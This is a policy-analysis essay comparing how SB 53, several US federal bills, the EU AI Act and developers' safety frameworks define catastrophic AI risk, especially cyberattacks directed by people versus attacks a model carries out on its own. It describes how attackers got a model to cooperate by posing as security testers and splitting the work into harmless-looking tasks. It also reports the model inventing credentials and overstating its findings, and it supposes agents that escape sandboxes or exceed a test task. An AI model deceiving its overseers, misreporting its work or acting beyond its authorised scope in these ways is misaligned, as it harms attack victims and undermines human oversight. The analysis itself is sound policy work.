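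People directed the campaign. They chose the targets and persuaded the model to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. They also split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently, while the operators contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort.

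The operators stepped in when the campaign escalated. They approved the move from scouting a target to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further and decided which data to take. In one example in the report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. In both examples, the person accounted for at most a seventh of the working time.

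Other researchers have doubted Anthropic's estimate of how much of the attack the model carried out on its own, as Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a hostile online commentary, objected that the company had published no internet addresses, file signatures or logs that other defenders could check. Anthropic explained that it based its estimate on the pace and pattern of the requests. At the peak, the model carried out several operations per second, too many for a person to have ordered each one. That is decent evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but it cannot establish a figure as exact as 80 to 90 per cent. Outsiders have also had to rely on the company's account of the underlying data.

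The report also contains evidence that the model needed supervision. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, including credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its claims carefully, so Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If this campaign had caused more than a billion dollars of damage, it would probably still fall outside SB 53's cyberattack item, which covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. This assumes that the attackers' own oversight counts. Theirs was very likely meaningful, because the operators reviewed the model's findings, could refuse permission and checked its results. Their share of the work matters less than their power to approve it, since someone who does a tenth of the work can still make every important decision. Lawyers on either side could quote Anthropic, which wrote of "minimal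 human oversight" in its executive summary and put "human supervision" in a later heading. If the critics are right to doubt the campaign's autonomy, the case for excluding it is stronger.

An attorney general's one good answer would be that the campaign was not a single piece of conduct. Claude worked for hours between approvals, and each of those stretches could count as conduct that nobody supervised. SB 53 uses the terms "conduct" and "single incident" but has no rule for dividing up a long operation. The argument would be strongest if the damage came from something the operators had not approved. If they had authorised the model to copy a database and it had wiped the database instead, they would have supervised the operation as a whole but not the act that did the damage.

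### A $1.2 billion attack at each step

Suppose an attack on a power grid destroys $1.2 billion of transformers and other equipment in a single incident and injures nobody. Assume that a frontier model materially contributed to the damage and that the risk was foreseeable. SB 53 counts both tangible and intangible property, as Counsel Stack's copy shows, but the example uses physical damage because people could dispute whether lost business is property. The table applies SB 53's three items to the five steps from human direction to autonomy and treats oversight by any human, including the attacker, as relevant.

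| What the model does | Help with a CBRN weapon | Cyberattack without meaningful oversight | Evading control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the attacker's questions | Clear: no | Clear: no | Arguable: probably no |
| Writes tools that the attacker runs | Clear: no | Clear: no | Arguable: probably no |
| Carries out most of the attack while a person approves key steps | Clear: no | Arguable: probably no | Arguable: probably no |
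| Pursues a goal given once | Clear: no | Arguable: probably yes | Arguable: probably no if the goal was the attack, probably yes if the model exceeded a harmless goal |
| Acts against or without instructions | Clear: no | Clear: yes, if nobody was supervising | Arguable: probably yes |

The weapons item never applies, because malicious code is not a CBRN weapon. The federal FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to its equivalent item, which might change the result. In the first two rows, the model only gives advice or writes code, and a person carries out the attack. If the advice was already public in a similar form, the exclusion for public information would be a further obstacle to coverage.

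The cyberattack item in SB 53 probably gives a different result when the attacker approves the model's actions than when he gives it a single instruction, even if his purpose, the model's skills and the damage are the same. The attacker has no reason to care about this difference, because SB 53 puts its duties on developers, but how the developer's risk is classified depends on how closely he supervised the model.

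The last row is clear only if nobody was supervising the model. If a technician was properly supervising it when it attacked the grid, whether the cyberattack item applies also becomes arguable, and the control item matters more. The model seems to have evaded control if it acted against instructions. This is less certain if it acted without instructions, because a model that nobody has tried to restrain has not obviously evaded anyone.

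### Does defeating the safeguards count as evasion?

The "probably no" entries in the last column depend on how a court treats a user who defeats a model's safeguards, as the GTG-1002 operators did by pretending to be security testers. If that counts as the model "evading the control" of its developer, SB 53 covers most serious directed attacks, because a well-protected model would refuse to help unless the user defeated its safeguards.

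There is a reasonable case for this reading. The developer trained the model to refuse such work and the model did it anyway, so in one sense it was outside the developer's control. The statute does not require the model to have intended to escape, and evading the developer's control is probably enough even if the model was obeying its user.

The item's wording counts against this reading, though, because it covers an incident in which the model does the evading. Here a person evaded the developer's rules by lying to a model that then did as he asked. Anthropic may also have kept a good deal of control, since it banned the accounts involved in the GTG-1002 campaign as it found them, which it could hardly have done if Claude had escaped. The Assembly committee's analysis also treated misuse and evasion as different things, describing frameworks that would explain whether risks arise "from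 misuse or model evasion". That distinction would mostly disappear if defeating a safeguard always counted as evasion, because most misuse would then count as evasion too.

This reading would also make the oversight condition nearly useless. The drafters covered cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful supervision, so it would be strange for the next item to cover a supervised attack whenever the supervisor had tricked the model. The reading would also perversely treat a model as evading control if a criminal got around its developer's safeguards, but not if the developer had carelessly built none.

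The reading should therefore fail in ordinary cases. It becomes much stronger if the user persuades the model to disable the developer's monitoring or copy itself somewhere the developer can't reach. Then the model itself evades control, even though a person asked it to.

### Why developers must still assess the capability

A good reply to the claim that SB 53 leaves a gap is that the definition concerns foreseeable risk, and a developer assessing a model before release does not know who will supervise it. A model that can do most of an attack for a person can usually do much of the same work unsupervised, and some criminals will foreseeably leave it running. The developer must therefore consider the capability under the cyberattack item, even if other criminals would supervise the model.

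For planning and testing, the reply is mostly right, because the same skills matter in both kinds of attack. Many safeguards also work against both. A developer that monitors accounts to catch criminals who leave a model unattended will also catch some who direct it themselves. The committee's reference to misuse shows that legislators expected the frameworks to cover harmful users as well as harmful models.

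The reply is weaker for a model that is dangerous only with human help. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people caught Claude's false claims and decided when to proceed. Another model might fail every test in which it works alone, because it keeps relying on credentials it has invented, and still be very useful to a skilled team. Its developer could then conclude that the model posed no material risk of an unsupervised attack. Under the more likely reading of SB 53, the developer would not have to test how much damage the team could do with it. How much more current models can do with a skilled team than alone is an empirical question, and the difference should shrink as models become more reliable.

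The reply no longer works once an attack has happened, because the attack either was or wasn't meaningfully supervised, and that can decide whether the developer must report it. In the $1.2 billion example nobody is hurt, so the incident categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. Unless the model deceived its developer, the only category left is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If the attacker approved every important step, the developer can argue that the harm came from a directed attack, which is not a listed risk. The attorney general could reply that the same dangerous capability caused the damage. But the developer would probably have the better argument, because a capability that could have been used without supervision is different from an attack carried out without it.

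The developer may not know how carefully the operators read what they approved. Anthropic could see requests and approvals passing through its service, but it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. A company whose model weights are freely available may see nothing. In a case like this, a developer might spend its 15-day reporting period trying to establish how closely a foreign intelligence officer supervised the model.

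OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This change would address breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but it would leave open how to classify an attack that a paying customer directs after the model's release.

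## Where do the federal bills draw the line?

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover some of the cyberattacks that California's law probably misses. Its weapons provision covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as with a nerve agent or a nuclear bomb, and it applies no matter how closely a person supervises the model. Other federal proposals treat such attacks differently, and some exist only in outline.

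None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The July text is a likely starting point for a new version, so its wording matters even if the bill never passes.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released their first version, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The 269-page draft dealt mainly with model safety and the effects of AI on workers, according to Roll Call (2026).

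The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, has California's three routes with some changes in wording. Help with a CBRN weapon counts if it "is not publicly available", whether or not it is expert-level. A simple but unpublished tip that let a novice keep a toxin stable might therefore count under the federal draft but not in California. The draft covers a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model only if there is "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". It also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

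The June draft thus treated directed cyberattacks much as California had. This is odd because, according to LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she was motivated to support the draft by the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. An attack by a skilled hacker who used Mythos and watched it closely would probably have fallen outside her draft.

In other respects the June definition was looser than California's. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. If an unsupervised agent stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the $1.2 billion total would have met the threshold. The draft also had no general exclusion for public information and did not exclude falls in share prices from damage. It was arguably stricter on causation, because the harm had to occur "as a result of" what the model did. Courts often take such words to mean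 that the harm would not have happened otherwise, while California requires only a material contribution.

By late July the drafters had adopted California's wording on nearly all of these points. The House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a single incident and a material contribution, and it excludes publicly accessible information and losses in the value of equity. The developer of the agent that robbed 600,000 people could now argue that each robbery was a separate incident. But the drafters also added cyber weapons, which California's law does not include, to the item on weapons.

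### What "cyber weapon" adds

In the grid attack, the FRONTIER Act's new wording matters most when the model writes malicious code and the attacker runs it himself. California's cyberattack item doesn't apply, because a person carries out the attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model has helped to develop a cyber weapon, assuming the code counts as one. If the code destroys $1.2 billion of transformers, the harm was caused in one of the ways the Act lists, regardless of how closely the attacker was watching the model.

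The help must still go beyond what is public, under two separate provisions of the bill. The weapons item covers only assistance that is not publicly available, and a separate exclusion, like California's, removes publicly accessible information. If a model merely reproduces well-known ransomware with a few names changed, the developer can rely on both provisions. Neither applies if the model finds a flaw unknown to the maker of the utility's control software and writes code to exploit it, because nobody has published the flaw or the code.

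The exclusion prevents a developer from citing another foundation model as the public source, but the weapons item has no such limit. If a rival company has released a model that gives the same help to anyone who downloads it, the developer could argue that the help is now "publicly available" in the ordinary sense. A court should probably reject this argument, since otherwise the exclusion's reference to foundation models would have no effect in weapons cases. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also describes the help as "not otherwise publicly available", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of sources other than AI models. The drafters could settle the matter by repeating the exclusion's wording in the weapons item.

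Attacks in which a person approves the key steps are harder to classify. If the model writes the code that breaks into the utility, the new wording should apply even though the attacker approved every stage. But some attacks need no special code. For example, the model might write emails that trick engineers into giving up their passwords, and a person might then guide it through the utility's own control software to cut the power. The model would have done most of the work in a ruinous attack, but it is hard to say what the weapon was. California's draft of July 2025 would have covered this case, because it applied to any model that could "assist in a cyberattack". The FRONTIER Act restores only part of what California's legislators removed.

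A developer might try to narrow the new wording further to exclude supervised cyberattacks, but the argument for doing so is weak. It holds that Congress can't have meant to cover supervised attacks under weapons, because the next item in the bill covers cyberattacks only when nobody meaningfully oversees the model. But the definition applies if a model does "any of the following", and adding "cyber" to the weapons item would have been almost pointless if it reached only the unsupervised attacks that the next item already covers.

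The practical effect would be greatest for a model that is dangerous only when skilled people use it. California's law probably lets the developer ignore what a skilled team could do with the model, but the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to assess how much the model helps such a team write malicious code.

The wording would also make some incidents easier to classify. A developer may be unable to tell how closely the attacker supervised its model, but it can often check its records to see whether the model wrote the code. Experts can compare that code with what was already public.

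The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government also matters more once the list includes cyber weapons, because military and intelligence agencies build them. If an agency lawfully used a model to develop one, the definition would presumably exclude the resulting risk. The bill does not address whether the exclusion would still apply if criminals then stole the weapon and used it. The developer would say that the risk came from lawful federal work rather than the theft, and the victims would disagree.

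### Three terms without definitions

The bill's definitions section (Section 2) does not define "cyber weapon", "cyberattack" or "loss of control".

Software usually reveals less about its owner's intent than the material for a chemical weapon does, because a security firm may test a bank's defences with the same program that a thief uses to get in. A court could read "cyber weapon" narrowly by looking at the other weapons in the list, all of which can kill many people or make a place unusable. That reading would cover code that makes a turbine shake itself apart, but might not cover ransomware that locks a hospital's computers. A court could also read the term broadly, as any code that someone develops or releases to attack a computer system.

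The broad reading seems better because the harm threshold already excludes small cases. A program that steals one person's photographs does not create a foreseeable risk of a billion dollars in damage. The narrow reading would leave out some very expensive attacks because the code involved was too ordinary. But the broad reading would burden companies that sell models for finding software flaws so that defenders can fix them. Almost every model that does this well could also help an attacker, so developers would have to treat a commercially valuable capability as a potential source of catastrophic risk and show how they keep it from customers who would use it for attacks.

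It is unclear whether spying alone would count as a "cyberattack" under the bill. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign wanted to copy information, not to break anything. The bill counts intangible property, so the theft of valuable designs might qualify as a loss, but the victim of copying still has the original. The bill also sets no test of intention for a cyberattack. It covers murder, assault, extortion and theft if the conduct would be a crime when committed by an individual, but it applies no such condition to cyberattacks. An agent that strayed from a security test into a real company's network might therefore have carried out a cyberattack, even if a person who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime.

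The list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control", while the definition of catastrophic risk uses "evading control". California counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the FRONTIER Act drops that requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill by a non-lawyer, concludes that any model that broke out of its testing sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, would trigger a report. That is a natural reading, but the drafters may have meant different things by the two phrases. If a model leaves its sandbox and an automatic monitor stops it four seconds later, the model has evaded control, but one could reasonably argue that the developer never lost control of it.

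Developers couldn't be sure they were complying until these questions were answered. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose rules must set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, including how developers choose thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Those rules could explain what counts as a dangerous cyber capability. The licensed organisations that verify the largest developers' safeguards would also propose benchmarks, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. Until those rules and benchmarks are in place, two companies with equally capable models could choose different thresholds and both claim to follow the statute.

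Officials would have less freedom to change the law's scope. The Under Secretary could raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that bring a developer under the bill, but not lower them. Trahan's summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow" and mentions no authority to expand the definition to cover a new route to catastrophe, so Congress would have to make that change. Trahan issued a revised summary on 19 November without new bill text, so the July wording is the latest available.

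### Which risks does Anthropic's draft cover?

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, is dated 29 September 2026. No member of Congress had introduced it when Politico reported on it on 16 October. The company confirmed that day that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Anthropic's draft bill uses the term "enumerated risk" for the dangers its main provisions address. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the government could seek to block a model only over an imminent risk from one of three sources: the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. The bill's harm threshold matches California's.

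The list is based on the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research and development. Anthropic chose these four because it considers their harms severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of frontier models in the near term. It expects these priorities to change as understanding improves.

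The framework's fourth category, automated research, has no equivalent in California's law or the FRONTIER Act. It covers such research only in "key domains that could accelerate or amplify" the other three risks. A model that designed a much more capable successor could qualify if the successor would be better at breaking into power grids. Such work is neither misuse nor necessarily autonomous conduct, because a company's own engineers may order it and supervise it properly without anyone intending harm.

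Under the framework, developers would have to test for this risk and publish the results. The press accounts do not list it among the grounds for blocking a model. If those accounts are complete, the government could not act against a model just for speeding up dangerous research. It would have to wait until the research produced an imminent risk of one of the other kinds, and by then it may be rather late to act.

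#### Directed attacks in the draft

Public accounts do not make clear whether Anthropic's draft covers a cyberattack that a person directs. CNA and Baker Botts's client summary both refer simply to "a cyberattack", without mentioning a condition about human oversight. That is only weak evidence that the draft has no such condition, because summaries of California's law often leave out the same condition.

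The June framework doesn't resolve the point. The term "offensive cyber operations" naturally includes operations that people run, which are most of the ones governments worry about. But the framework recommends in a footnote that catastrophic risk be defined in line with SB 53, which has the oversight condition. Baker Botts noted that the draft bill uses language from California's laws, so Anthropic may well have copied that condition too. If it did, its proposed federal law might not cover a more destructive version of the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic itself exposed.

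#### Alex Bores's objection

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, objected that the draft was weaker in some places than existing state laws. He gave "types of risks covered" as one example, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Bores did not say which types he meant, but comparing the draft with California and Illinois law suggests several.

The clearest difference between Anthropic's federal draft and the state measures is in the weapons they cover. California's law covers all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so does Illinois's SB 315, according to the law firm Akerman. Anthropic's draft, as reported, covers only biological weapons, so a model that helped a terrorist make nerve gas would fall under state law but not under this part of the federal draft. Press accounts of the draft also don't mention murder, assault,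 extortion or theft by an unsupervised model, all of which California's law includes. They refer to a model that evades its developer's controls, while California's law also covers one that evades its user's.

Based on the reported text, Bores was right about the number of routes, but the effect on safety is harder to judge. Leaving out nuclear weapons may matter little, because a would-be bomb maker has more trouble getting nuclear material than getting advice. That reasoning is weaker for chemical weapons, whose ingredients can be easier to obtain and which could injure more than 50 people in a crowded station. On the other hand, Anthropic's framework covers automated research, which the state laws do not list, and its draft might cover directed cyberattacks if it has no oversight condition.

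Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's thezvi post. Cimino said that the text translated the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and he agreed that parts of it could be better. He identified four main criticisms, none of them about the types of risk. They concerned preemption, the power to block models, the harm threshold and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents.

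Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. That partly answers people who think 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high, because it shows that the company did not invent the figures. It doesn't answer Bores's point, since a bill can copy California's threshold and still leave out most of the weapons California's law covers. Cimino's reply about the summer's incidents is more relevant to the routes. He said that the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which describes the Hugging Face breach fairly well.

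Another critic, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, was less concerned with the list of risks. He considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it gave officials little power to make rules and less power in an emergency, but he thought it "pretty reasonable" on the whole.

### Defining the risk by its target

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a different approach with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents".

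According to Biometric Update, these incidents include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. Scheming usually means that a model deceives people to pursue aims they would not approve of. The list mixes what people do with models, what models do on their own, and damage to society that may have no single culprit.

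This avoids the trouble over supervision in the grid attack. A threat to critical infrastructure counts as one whether a criminal approves every step, gives a single order or has no involvement. California's SB 1047 took the same approach to attacks on critical infrastructure, identifying them by their target. The drawback is that coverage then depends on what is attacked. A billion-dollar attack on a chain of department stores might not count as a threat to infrastructure, and if the attackers were domestic criminals, it would not be weaponization by a foreign adversary either.

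The broad list makes more sense in a testing programme than in a shutdown law, because officials can study whether a model might weaken economic competition without deciding whether to switch it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), partly because it would help the government understand a fast-changing technology. But developers would have to take part in the tests before deploying their models, so a vague item on the list could still delay a release if officials could not agree on how to test for it.

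| Text and status | Help with weapons | Cyberattack that a person closely directs | Harm by an unsupervised model | Escape from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced 29 September 2025 | Weaponization by foreign adversaries | Covered if it threatens critical infrastructure; otherwise depends on the attacker | Threats to critical infrastructure | Loss of control and scheming |
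| Great American AI Act, discussion draft of 2 June 2026 | CBRN, if the help is not public | Not covered if the oversight is meaningful | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion and theft | Evading developer or user |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July 2026 | CBRN and cyber, if the help is not public | Covered if the model helped develop or release a cyber weapon | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion and theft | Evading developer or user |
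| Anthropic's draft, as reported in October 2026 | Biological | Unclear | Cyberattack | Evading the developer's controls |

### Proposals still in outline

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, gave the narrowest description of a federal bill. In September 2026 he was working on the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor reported that the sponsors had not released the text, but that Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

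Cruz's description comes from a social media post and may not cover the whole bill, and Klobuchar spoke more generally of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems". If Cruz was describing the whole bill, it would leave out all cyberattacks and perhaps loss of control. It would then be close to a pure misuse law, and would not have covered any of the incidents that had alarmed Congress that summer.

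The Stop Rogue AI Act starts instead from the behaviour of AI agents themselves. A law limited to that behaviour would cover a model that attacked the grid during an unrelated job. If a criminal used a model to write malicious code, the law would leave the case to the police and would not require the developer to make such misuse harder.

The SAFE AI Act outline, Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, and the legislative principles that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei set out on 30 November are not statutory texts. An outline can include a promise to address cyberattacks but leave the hardest choice to whoever drafts the bill.

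## Where do the EU and the developers' own safety policies draw the line?

European Union law covers the risk of a serious cyberattack whether or not a person directs it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to manage "systemic risk", a term broad enough to include deliberate misuse, a model's own behaviour and many other risks. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss that the harm must reach. The leading developers' safety policies also cover both criminal misuse and harmful behaviour by the models themselves, but the companies can rewrite those policies when they choose.

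### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products and companies that depend on the model.

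The definition does not list routes to harm. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of risks, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination. It mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and it lists misuse and a model's level of autonomy among the factors that affect the size of a risk. Autonomy can therefore make a risk worse, but the Act does not require it for coverage, whereas California's cyberattack item does.

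Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test their models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using them. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the US laws.

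### The Code of Practice and its four risks

Article 55 contains very little detail about which risks developers should test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies that detail in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way.

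CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four "specified" risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The CBRN item covers the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use a weapon. It does not require the model's help to be expert-level. The cyber item also covers enabling attacks, specifically large-scale, sophisticated ones, including those on critical infrastructure. Its examples include lowering barriers for malicious actors and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. It would cover a model-assisted attack on a power grid even if the attacker approved every step.

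If anything, the cyber wording fits human attackers better than it fits models. A model that attacks the grid during an unrelated job has not "enabled" anyone in the usual sense. That case belongs more naturally under loss of control, which the Code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code treats this loss as a danger in itself and does not use it to decide whether some other harm counts. The loss need not be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, contrast this with the International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it.

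Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A government could direct a model to do this, or a model could do it without being told to.

Each of the four risks can arise with a human in charge. The Code mentions the level of human oversight only as one of several factors that can raise or lower a risk.

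Developers must also consider risks beyond these four. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, signatories compile a list of possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Examples include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. The developer then analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

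This wider search helps with cases that may not fit any of the specified risks, such as the agent that was told to test a single substation and blacked out a region. The developer might argue that the agent did not enable an attacker, and that staff could have shut it down at any moment had they noticed. Even if both arguments succeeded, a threat to a critical sector would still belong on the developer's list.

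### Open and closed lists

The US laws and bills mostly use closed lists, so a harm that arises in an unlisted way doesn't count, however bad it is.

The main advantage of the EU's open definition is that it can adapt. It has no single-incident rule, so in the case of the agent that robs 600,000 people, a developer would ask only whether the harm was significant and could spread at scale. If models create a danger in 2028 that nobody has yet thought of, European developers will already have a duty to look for it, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its statute to cover it.

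The drawback of this openness is that a developer can't be sure when it has finished looking for systemic risks. Two competent safety teams could disagree about whether emotional dependence on chatbots threatens public health enough to be systemic, and the Commission's AI Office could later disagree with either. The openness can also help a developer that wants to do less. The developer decides which risks to add to the four specified ones, so it can find reasons to add few, and the officials who check its work know less about the model than it does.

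A closed list gives a developer only somewhat more certainty. The number 50 is precise, but nobody can calculate before release how many people a model will help to kill, and "foreseeable and material risk" remains a matter of judgment. A developer could find the EU's cyber item easier to apply than California's, because the EU's doesn't depend on whether a human was overseeing the model.

The Code combines the two methods. Every signatory must assess four fixed risks and also run an open-ended search for others. A US legislature could adopt that structure without the EU's vocabulary. It could apply its strictest duties to a short list of risks, and separately require developers to look for other severe risks and disclose what they found.

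### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the clearest case of a human-directed risk that the EU specifies and the US lists omit. Adding it to California's list would change little, because the threshold counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A foreign government could use a model to swing an election without causing any of these, so legislators would have to change the threshold as well as the list to cover that harm.

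There is now fairly good evidence that models can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

These results show that models can persuade people, but persuading someone to donate is very different from swinging an election. Study participants have agreed to take part, while a political campaign must first get voters' attention, and its opponents can use the same models. The harm would also be hard to measure, since nobody can rerun an election without the chatbots. This evidence supports the EU's decision to make developers study manipulation, but it would be difficult to use as grounds for a law that let officials halt a model.

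The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most severe risks, covered persuasion. OpenAI removed it from version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on the ground that persuasion did not meet the company's definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision.

In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society must respond to persuasive AI but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the old policy's highest threshold described a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. His argument is stronger at that extreme. A model that persuasive could talk a control-room engineer into cutting the power, and the result would be severe by any definition. Today's models may be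 nowhere near that level, but the purpose of a threshold is to help a company recognize when models approach it.

In May 2026, a year after dropping manipulation from its own policy, OpenAI addressed it again because of European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, covers all four of the Code's specified risks in wording close to the Code's own, but its treatment of manipulation is thin. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It also sets no capability tiers for manipulation, though it does for the other three risks.

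### What the developers' policies track

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, which requires safeguards or security controls, and a Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The policy distinguishes misuse from autonomy when it sets out safeguards, not when it classifies capabilities. It treats "a malicious user" and "a misaligned model" as separate ways the same capability could cause harm. OpenAI might guard against a malicious user by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts or restricting access to trusted customers. For a misaligned model, the company might show that the model follows instructions reliably, that people and other AI systems would catch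 it if it did not, or that it lacks the access needed to do damage.

Once a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it to customers, and safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers the misalignment safeguards. High biological capability triggers only the misuse safeguards, presumably because OpenAI worries more about terrorists using a model to make biological weapons than about a model making them on its own.

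OpenAI also lists capabilities that need more research before it tracks them fully. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. Another is autonomous replication, the ability to survive, spread and resist shutdown "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". Because this definition applies whether or not someone gave the order, it avoids the statutes' problem with the overlap between human-directed and autonomous harm.

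OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework handles the overlap differently, covering the whole range from human direction to autonomy and using it to measure how dangerous a model is. Its cyber tiers run from help with known methods of attack, through automation that lets a small group do much more, to a model that can plan and execute a novel attack "given only a high-level desired goal". This is roughly the same range as in the grid example.

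Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also covers both kinds of risk. An older version, which ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces, set one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, and another for models that could automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. The second threshold later led to a requirement about models' own behaviour. According to Anthropic, once a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks from models "pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them. The February 2026 rewrite kept thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, and added one for models in a position to carry out high-stakes sabotage.

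The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classed CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as misuse. OpenAI had stopped tracking manipulation five months earlier. Google's framework dealt separately with a model's own behaviour, through tests for capabilities that could "undermine human control", as quoted by Stix and colleagues.

| Policy | Mainly misuse by people | Mainly the model's own behaviour | Both |
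|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Self-improvement; undermining safeguards | Cybersecurity; autonomous replication |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Cyber offence |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | High-stakes sabotage | Automated research |
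| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Undermining human control | Automated AI research |

### How much work would a broad definition add?

Developers with policies like these already test for the relevant capabilities and plan safeguards against both criminals and misaligned models. A legal definition that covered both misuse and autonomous conduct would therefore add less work for them than one would expect from its length.

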